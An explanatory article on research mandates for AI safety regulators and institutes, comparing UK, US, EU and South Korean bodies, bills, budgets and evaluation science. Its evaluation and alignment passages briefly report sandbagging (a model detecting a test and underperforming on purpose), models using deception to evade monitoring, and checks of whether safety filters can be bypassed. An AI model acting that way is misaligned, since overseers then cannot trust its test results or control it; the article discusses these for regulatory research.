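# Research mandates for AI safety regulators, and the risk of dependence on the evaluation science they oversee

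## What is a research mandate for an AI safety regulator?

A research mandate is a public body's legal duty or power to carry out or fund research. It is distinct from the powers to make and enforce rules, although one body may hold all three. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to study or oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws and bills direct such a body to do its own research on how to test AI systems, how the systems work inside, and how to make them act as intended.

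Most of this concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often define them by how much computing power a company used to train them. The companies that build these models also do most of the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as a reason for public bodies to get involved, since no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results.

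### Regulators and institutes

A regulator is a public body that can bind companies through rules, licences, orders or penalties. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test and research advanced AI, usually lack this power.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, is an example of a regulator that does its own laboratory work. It puts crash-test dummies in cars and runs the cars into walls, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Government researchers analyse and publish the data, and the agency sets national standards.

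The nearest equivalent for AI is the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Until August 2026, the office could deal with model developers only informally. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers it has had since then, which escalate in steps. The office can first demand documents. If those do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, withdraw the model from the market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for withholding information or access.

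The office used the first of these powers within weeks. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of formal requests in late August 2026 covered model safety and security, including evaluations by outsiders. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Much of the office's work still consists of talking with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. From the outside, this can look much like an institute's work, but unlike an institute, the office can compel a company to cooperate if it refuses.

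### The British and American institutes

In November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety in England, the UK and the US both announced institutes whose core work was research.

The UK government gave its AI Safety Institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive foundational safety research, and to help information flow between governments, companies and researchers. It included research because testing might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk. The government also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's position is roughly the same today, though it is now called the AI Security Institute. It is a research organisation within a government department. It tests leading models before their release and gets access to them by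 collaborating with the companies.

The U.S. Department of Commerce placed its new AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with a long record in measurement and laboratory science (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks.

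Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, explained the design in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly called it "an unusual function for a government entity" to combine testing, guidance and research. Kelly said the reason was that so many basic questions were still open, including how the models work, why they produce some of their outputs and which safeguards are effective. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why one body should do both fundamental research, which Allen associated with the National Science Foundation, and testing, which Allen associated with the car-safety agency. Kelly answered that NIST had a long history of fundamental research, and that research, testing and guidance should inform one another in a field moving so quickly. Guidance would need constant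 revision, so the people who wrote it had to follow the research and help drive it.

Kelly also said the institute had to be nimble because frontier models were so new and changed so fast. Kelly gave this as the reason the institute focused on research and was "not a regulatory organization". A regulator with a research mandate combines that kind of research with the binding powers the institute lacked.

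Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, with a new emphasis on national security and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias, although the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to evaluate. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, was therefore not quite right when he said the institute's work "won't change".

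The American institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and gave the center a list of tasks built on voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and evaluations of risks to national security. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that, for the time being, the order defines the new term as the same technologies. By early November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At that point it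 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Much of the center's published work still carries the name CAISI.

Neither institute began with a research mandate in the strict sense. The British one started from a policy paper. In January 2026, MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, was preparing a bill to write CAISI into law. Obernolte valued the center's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that regulate particular sectors. On that view, CAISI provides tools to regulators but is not a regulator itself.

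### Evaluation, interpretability and alignment

Three fields of research come up again and again in discussions of these bodies.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, a public body might test how much a model helps an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* proposes measuring this by having some volunteers attempt a range of hacking tasks with an AI model and others attempt them with only the internet. Specialists call the difference between the two groups' performance "uplift".

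How to run such a study well is a research question. In December 2026 NIST was asking for public comments on CAISI's draft practices for measuring uplift. This work belongs to evaluation science, the study of how to build tests of AI models and what the results can show. The field is young, and UK AISI says that researchers do not agree on methods or even vocabulary, that the measuring tools are immature, and that the data analysis is often haphazard. Models frequently do not show their full abilities unless testers use special techniques to draw them out, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks a skill or that the testers did not find the right technique.

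A worse possibility is that the model detects the test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is one reason for public bodies to take an interest in interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long strings of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to detect patterns in the activations that are associated with a property such as deception. UK AISI is investigating whether a probe can catch a model that is hiding a dangerous ability. It wants to compare such methods with others that examine only a model's inputs and outputs, since each may have advantages in different situations.

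Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. UK AISI asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how we can improve this. One narrower question is whether any training method can guarantee that a model is honest. The institute's alignment team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a training process has converged (roughly, has run until it settles), then some claim about the resulting system holds. The team combines proofs with experiments because someone also has to show that real training converges, or gets close enough, and that the theory applies to real models.

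### Three functions of research

The purpose of the research also matters. A public body may want to develop a better test, check what a company has told it, or understand something that nobody yet understands.

*Developing test methods.* This sort of research produces tests that other people can use. For example, UK AISI published AgentHarm, a set of tasks that measures whether AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks, often with other software) comply with harmful requests. UK AISI found that leading models were surprisingly compliant, even when the testers used no tricks to get round the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited the work.

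A regulator does confirmatory research to check a company's safety claims, not to develop the technology. For example, if a developer reports that a filter stops its model from helping with weapons, the regulator would test whether it can get past the filter. UK AISI has done technically similar work on early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard of this general type. But UK AISI is not a regulator and could not have ordered changes if the safeguard had failed. The same experiment by the EU AI Office could form part of an investigation that ends in a fine.

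*Open-ended science* is research with no particular claim to check and perhaps no test to improve, such as the search for asymptotic guarantees. The UK government originally intended its institute to take up promising research that companies and universities were neglecting. Some of this work comes close to developing the technology. For example, UK AISI studies how to remove a narrow harmful ability from a model without damaging its other abilities, and a developer could build a successful method directly into its products.

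The boundaries are not firm. UK AISI now uses AgentHarm, which came out of its research, to test companies' safeguards before a release, including some tasks held back from the public version. In Europe the overlap is deliberate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes a single office responsible for developing methods to evaluate general-purpose models and for investigating whether companies have broken the rules.

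### Two forms of dependence

The debate over research mandates centers on competence and independence. Supporters worry mostly that a regulator that does no research cannot judge companies competently, while critics worry that one that does its own research may become dependent in two ways. Company dependence is reliance on the regulated companies for access, staff, money or methods. A regulator that can study a model's internals only with the developer's help may hesitate to antagonize that developer. Method dependence is reliance on tests whose flaws the regulator cannot see or has reason not to admit. An agency that spent years building a test and then used it to clear a dozen models would have to reopen its own decisions if the test turned out to be faulty.

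Company dependence can lead to capture, the steering of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates. Method dependence can mislead a regulator even when no company has influenced it, and the resulting errors can go against a company or in its favour. External review, the scrutiny of a regulator's findings by people outside its control, is therefore important. Some proposals would move assessments from government to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. An IVO also needs access and methods, and it may need the developers' business as well.

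## What do existing laws and bills tell these bodies to research?

CAISI still has no statute of its own. In 2026, members of the US House of Representatives wrote three texts that would give a legal basis to the center or to a new office doing part of its work, but Congress has passed none of them. The texts differ in how they combine research with power over companies.

The broadest of these measures is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would establish CAISI by law, give it a research duty and put it in charge of licensing IVOs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up, leaving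 the research center and the oversight of developers in separate bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a substitute text for H.R. 9363, would create its version of the center inside NIST as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation." The new section would go in the same 2020 law, under the same section number, that the discussion draft had set aside for CAISI.

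The oversight duties are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill assigns these duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI.

The EU and South Korea have laws in force. The EU AI Act directs the Commission to build expertise through the AI Office, and the Commission's decision of January 2024 sets out the office's tasks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists what it should study. UK AISI has no founding statute. Peter Kyle said in November 2024 that a planned bill would make it an arm's-length body, but the institute is still part of a government department.

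| | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 substitute | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and Commission decision | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | CAISI | Center for AI Security and Innovation, in NIST | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | AI Office | AI safety institute under the science minister |
| Research duty | Research on the capabilities, risks and assessment of advanced AI | A programme of "measurement research" | None | Develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluation | Research on risks, policy, evaluation methods and safety technology |
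| Subjects named | Evaluation, interpretability, robustness | Evaluation; interpretability as a topic for standards | Assessment of catastrophic risk, by IVOs | Evaluation; alignment only in passing | Evaluation |
| Binding powers | Licenses IVOs; refers violations to the Attorney General | None | Makes rules and licenses IVOs; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model | Demands information, evaluates and restricts models, fines companies | None for the institute; the minister can investigate and order corrections |
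| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No sum; fees for registration only | No sum in the Act | No sum in the Act |
| Duty to publish | Summaries of audit findings | None; publication is optional | Final emergency orders | None for evaluation results | None for the institute |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | For IVOs | None | For IVOs and auditors | For outside experts | None for the institute |
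| Status, December 2026 | Discussion draft, since split up | Not passed | Introduced, under revision | In force | In force |

### Research duties

The Great American AI Act draft gives CAISI's director 27 duties. The twenty-fifth is the general research duty, a single line on "studies, evaluations, and research" into the capabilities, risks and assessment of advanced AI systems. It would cover nearly everything UK AISI does now, including open-ended science, but a director could also satisfy it with a few reports a year. It would compete for staff with duties that have little to do with frontier safety, such as listing occupations to prioritize for AI training.

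Another of the 27 duties is more specific. The center would have to coordinate or develop methods for testing AI systems, including by cataloguing the metrics and methods that industry and universities already use and testing whether they work. This is evaluation science in the full sense, and it bears on method dependence because a legal duty to check whether tests work gives a body at least one formal reason to look for flaws in its own tests.

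The draft requires the director to consult the White House science office, three cabinet departments and the intelligence agencies when developing evaluation methods. It does not require the director to consult any scientist outside government.

The H.R. 9363 substitute has a narrower research mandate, oddly placed within the center's first task, which is to define "covered artificial intelligence system". The term means the kind of system with implications for national or economic security. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition, which it could update later. As part of this task, it "shall carry out a program of measurement research" to understand and benchmark what AI systems can and cannot do over time.

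Read strictly, the research exists to support the definition, so the center could end it once the definition had settled, though the words "over time" suggest something more permanent. The substitute also lets the director take any other action needed for the center's general activities, which include supporting American leadership in AI research. A willing director could therefore do a good deal of research, but the text requires only research on measurement. The substitute would have the center plan that research in consultation with outside bodies, including AI developers.

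South Korea's law is more specific about what to research but imposes a weaker obligation. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act lists the analysis of safety risks, policy research, research on evaluation criteria and methods, and research on safety technology and standards. But under the article, the minister "may" operate the institute and is not required to. This makes no practical difference for now, because the minister set one up in 2024, before the law took effect. A later minister who wanted to save money could use that discretion to stop operating it.

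Under the Commission's decision, the AI Office is to develop evaluation tools and benchmarks, especially for very large models that pose systemic risks. The decision contains little about other kinds of research.

### Research without power

The H.R. 9363 substitute expressly denies the center's director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Companies would submit their systems for testing under voluntary agreements, in classified settings where necessary.

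If the center tested a new model under such an agreement and found that it gave real help with making a biological weapon, the director could send an assessment to the National Security Council or publish one, but could not order the company to do anything. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company had shared with the center to regulate the activity in question. The text leaves unclear whether this bar also covers results the center produced itself using a model the company had lent it, though a company's lawyers would surely argue that it does.

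The Great American AI Act draft contains the same bar, which fits badly with the rest of the text because the draft makes CAISI a regulator, at least of IVOs. The center would license them, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. Its power over developers would be less direct. It would receive the IVOs' audit results and refer violations to the Attorney General, who could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

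The ban on regulatory use covers information that companies provide under the same subsection that contains the licensing and auditing duties. Read literally, it might stop the government from acting on some of the audit material that the center exists to collect. The drafters probably meant to protect only what companies share voluntarily for research or testing, but section 102 does not make that distinction, which any law combining research with enforcement would need.

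The EU's AI Office already combines the two.

### Power without research

The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no research duty. The closest provision requires the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report annually on the state of the IVO market.

Yet the bill would require the new Under Secretary to make decisions that depend on research. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing IVOs. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's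 licence if advances in technology had made its methods obsolete.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to make such judgements. Under the bill, applicants propose the methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary can consult expert panels about particular risks. The bill does not assign anyone in government to develop methods or find out which ones work.

The bill's emergency powers have the same gap. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. Before making the finding required for a final order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment applying the department's published methods,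 "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". Otherwise, the finding would need only a factual basis and written reasons. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, though it does require regular reports to Congress on changes to them.

This may be deliberate. A government facing an emergency should not have to wait for the science to mature, and a provisional order would not require a technical assessment. But the developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A department with no tested methods of its own would have to find that evidence quickly, most likely in material from the developer or its IVO.

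The bill allows a kind of confirmatory research. The Under Secretary could require a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. An IVO would carry out the assessment, so the Under Secretary would only order it and read the result. The office might borrow CAISI's scientists, since both would sit in the Department of Commerce, but the bill does not provide for this.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. The department would first consult Commerce and intelligence officials, so part of the technical judgement would have to come from outside the department. The bill might also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) described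 the Commerce Secretary's emergency power as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government do the testing itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system, and those that refused would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to combining technical work with legal compulsion, but it mainly covers testing and gives the department little direction on open-ended science.

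### An office created in a definition

A more basic problem with the FRONTIER Act is that it barely creates the office it relies on. The Under Secretary for AI Security first appears in the list of definitions, in one sentence that requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint this person. The bill has no section establishing an office. It authorizes no money, grants no special power to hire technical staff, and lets the Under Secretary charge developers only for the cost of running a registration system.

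The method of appointment is also unusual. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, the new one would need neither nomination by the President nor confirmation by the Senate, despite receiving the unredacted versions of developers' safety reports and deciding who may audit them.

The 180 days for writing the rules would start on the day the bill became law, before the Secretary had appointed anyone. The new Under Secretary would have to find staff, consult the field and write the country's first licensing rules for AI auditors in whatever time was left. The office probably couldn't do research too, even if the bill required it.

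In the bill's defence, Congress often creates a post in one law and funds it in another, and the department could lend staff and money in the meantime. A page or two of amendments would fix most of the problem. But the Great American AI Act draft included a section establishing the center, a budget and hiring powers, and the drafters dropped these provisions when they moved the oversight duties to a new official.

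### Money and staff

The dollar figures in these texts are authorizations, which permit Congress to spend up to a certain amount. The money is available only if Congress appropriates it in a separate law.

The Great American AI Act draft authorizes $100 million a year for three years to cover everything in three of its sections, including licensing IVOs and handling incident reports. It reserves none of this money for research. Research would be the easiest work to postpone because, unlike incident reports and licence applications, it has no deadlines or applicants waiting for an answer.

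The center could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers, up to the full cost of its work under those sections. That work includes research, so the companies could be paying for it. The money would go into a separate Treasury account that the director could draw on without waiting for Congress.

The H.R. 9363 substitute authorizes $20 million a year for six years and no fees. Its center would not handle licensing, so it could spend a larger share of its budget on research, but the annual total is only a fifth of the earlier draft's.

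Both texts would let the Secretary of Commerce pay technical experts well above the normal federal scale, up to the vice president's salary. The substitute allows only 15 such appointments, while the earlier draft sets no limit for CAISI and would remove an existing limit of 15 at NIST.

CAISI's section in the earlier draft would expire three years after enactment, and the substitute would expire after five. If Congress passed the substitute this month, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the text authorizes money. Expiry dates are common in American law, and Congress often renews provisions that have lapsed. But three years is a short time to hire interpretability researchers, give them access to models and see results, especially when the candidates could have permanent jobs at AI companies.

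### Publication and conflicts of interest

None of the three House texts requires the government to publish its own research. The Great American AI Act draft comes closest. It requires CAISI to publish periodic, redacted summaries of what IVOs have found across their audits, but not its own studies and evaluations.

Under the H.R. 9363 substitute, the director "may" publish an evaluation if that seems appropriate. Anything the center publishes must go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, but only as far as the director considers this practicable. The substitute does not limit the director's discretion over publication to results that there are good reasons to keep secret, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards.

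Under the FRONTIER Act there is no research to publish, but decisions are more open. The Secretary of Commerce must publish every final emergency order, with redactions where necessary. Each order must include the written reasons for it, along with any technical assessment. Outside scientists could therefore examine at least part of the evidence behind the most drastic decisions. They would see much less of the routine work, because the bill exempts IVOs' and developers' submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

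The bill's conflict-of-interest rules apply to people outside government. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A company could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The bill adds no rules for the Under Secretary's staff, and the other two texts add none for the centers they would create. General federal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, but it does not deal with company dependence or method dependence, which affect a whole institution.

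The EU's law also focuses mainly on parties outside the regulator. It requires the independent experts who advise the AI Office or evaluate a model on its behalf to have no ties to AI developers.

### Which fields of research the texts name

All of these texts include evaluation in some form, and two of the American ones include interpretability. The Great American AI Act draft has a good definition of interpretability, which many researchers in the field would recognize as describing their own work. It covers how well people can understand the way a model represents concepts and forms intermediate plans, and how far they can trace the causes of harmful or deceptive behaviour.

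The definition also treats interpretability as a property that one model can have more of than another. Someone would then have to work out how to measure it, and the draft does not clearly assign that job. It mentions interpretability as an area of American leadership and as one of several topics on which the center should support voluntary standards. The center could study interpretability under its general research duty but would not be required to. The H.R. 9363 substitute keeps interpretability on its list of topics for standards but drops the definition.

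None of the provisions compared here lists alignment as a research subject. The word appears in the draft's table of contents, but there it means bringing American and foreign standards into line. The EU AI Act uses it in the technical sense, but only in passing. One recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions loss of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of risk. An annex requires developers of the riskiest models to describe the alignment work they have done. The Commission's decision does not direct the AI Office to do alignment work of its own.

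The FRONTIER Act covers alignment failures, though it doesn't use the word "alignment". It defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. A developer would have to report within 72 hours if a model used deception to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The government would therefore receive reports of the failures that alignment research tries to prevent, but the bill doesn't assign anyone in government to study them.

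A public body can do this research without a mandate: UK AISI has an alignment team, although no law required it to create one. But a mandate would make the work harder to stop. The British government removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025 just by announcing the change. If a statute had listed the subject, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to amend it. Of the texts compared here, South Korea's comes closest to offering this protection because it lists its subjects one by one. The American draft's broad wording would protect very little, since a director could drop any one topic and still be doing research on risks.

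### What happens in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and must restart the committee process. Nobody introduced the Great American AI Act draft in that form, so it has no formal status that could expire.

About four weeks remain. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an industry conference in September that the House Science Committee had cleared its parts of the package, and that the pieces could be combined into a single bill in time for a floor vote in December. None had reached the floor by then. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

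On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version of that bill, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until it is released, nobody outside the drafting can tell whether the new version gives the Under Secretary a budget or any research to do.

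Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president can veto their bills. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

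In Congress, the House Science Committee handles federal research, while Energy and Commerce writes consumer protection law, so neither covers all of a bill that gives one body both research duties and binding powers. A special committee on AI could consider the two together, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, Congress will probably put the two in separate bills again.

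## Why would a regulator fall behind without its own research?

The main argument for a research mandate is that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. The rules rely on tests to determine, for example, whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. These tests go out of date when new models pass them easily or gain abilities the tests don't cover. Supporters of a mandate argue that only people who do research on testing can tell when this has happened. Without such people, a regulator could keep enforcing a rule long after its test had stopped measuring anything useful.

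### The lag argument

The worry that regulators lag behind is much older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that it has become hard to change by the time they are plain. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, applied this to AI and proposed government monitoring as a remedy. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a company that a better-informed government might go on to regulate.

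Whittlestone and Clark thought governments relied too much on convening experts from time to time, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to measure AI systems directly, and often enough to see trends. A government might track scores on widely used benchmarks, for instance, or the computing power used for new models.

They wanted governments to do much of this in-house. Government staff would know which questions policymakers needed answered, and their skills would be useful to other departments. A government with its own data and tools could also use them to study new questions without depending on outsiders. Universities or companies could do some of the work under contract, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the core data.

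Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was in one respect more modest than today's research mandates. They wanted governments to study products already on the market, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. This would avoid much of the dependence on companies that worries critics, but governments would learn of a dangerous ability no sooner than the public did. UK AISI can give earlier warning because it tests models before release, which requires the companies' cooperation.

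Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, AI would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and ill-informed laws. Events in spring 2026 partly support this prediction. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, the White House hastily set up a task force after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

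But the US already had a research body, CAISI, which had existed under various names for more than two years, so having one was not enough to prevent the surprise. The think tank's explanation is that the center was too small.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) later made a similar argument by comparing AI with other sectors that governments already monitor closely. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a national AI laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The extract in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes effective regulation as a continuing research problem that calls for "an unusually close combination of research and regulation". In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, described being kept up at night by "the relative speed of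 the technology" compared with the governments that have to respond.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous system. That takes forecasting as well as measurement. The paper also concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that work to map possible threats has barely begun.

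### How quickly a test can go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verification of the 100% result.

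Suppose a regulator had received its powers on 31 March 2026 and, as in the FRONTIER Act, had 180 days to write its first rules, until 27 September. If those rules had used ARC-AGI-3 to separate exceptional models from ordinary ones, the test would have been useful for only about two months before a model got full marks. An annual review in September 2027 would have come about ten months too late. Even 180 days is quick, since major federal rules often take years.

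The gap between the two setups would also have caused trouble. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A rule requiring extra checks for any model that scored above 75% on that setup would have covered Fable but not Astra, even though Astra can solve every puzzle with different software around it. To avoid that mistake, the regulator needs someone who understands how much the surrounding software can add to a score.

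ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because it is a public challenge that companies compete to win, and it doesn't measure danger. Companies have less reason to train a model to do well on a test of how much the model helps with biological weapons. The Institute for Progress expects that CAISI's evaluations, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, and it bases its staffing plan for the center on that expectation.

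This objection is a real problem for the lag argument, especially as it comes from an organization that supports CAISI. It is more plausible for some tests than for others. A test of whether a model will reveal a particular dangerous recipe should stay useful as long as the recipe stays dangerous, but a test of whether a model can break into a simulated computer network stops distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones once they all succeed.

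The timeline is also poor evidence that a regulator needs its own researchers. By the end of November, a regulator could have learned from a blog that a model had beaten ARC-AGI-3. But outsiders can't monitor secret government tests this way, and those may include the tests that matter most for national security.

A score can also be misleading. The Institute for Progress describes how evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it got the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The claim that only researchers can tell what a score means is strongest here.

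### Money, staff and pay

CAISI has much less money than UK AISI, but press reports differ on how much less. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, ABC News put UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

The British figure is £66 million per financial year, according to the AI Security Institute. That is about $89 million at the rate used in October by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

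The press reports differ mainly because they count American funding differently. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which funds updates to government technology. Transformer added half of the loan to the appropriation and got $15 million. ABC News counted $10 million, which was the better figure by November because fiscal year 2026 had ended on 30 September.

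A third possible total is the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, which includes CAISI's $10 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited this figure in a letter about the 2027 budget.

| What the American figure includes | American total | UK AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation | $10 million | About 9 |
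| The appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | About 6 |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement | $55 million | About 1.6 |

The last comparison makes the US look better than it should, since much of NIST's other AI work has little to do with frontier models. Using the £240 million that the institute received in 2025, as reported in Mint's *AI oversight*, would make the UK look even better. The ratio to CAISI's $10 million would be more than 30 to one, but the £240 million would cover over three and a half years of spending at the current rate.

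The gap is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October but did not say over what period. If the government spread the money over three years, as it plans to do with a smaller award in the same package, the institute would have about £106 million a year.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. It has over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

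The extra capacity seems to produce results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Transformer reviewed the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, because companies choose what to include and may have left out problems that CAISI reported.

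American officials agree that CAISI needs more resources. At a hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, said that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company, and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Jay Obernolte said that the center would need close to $100 million a year.

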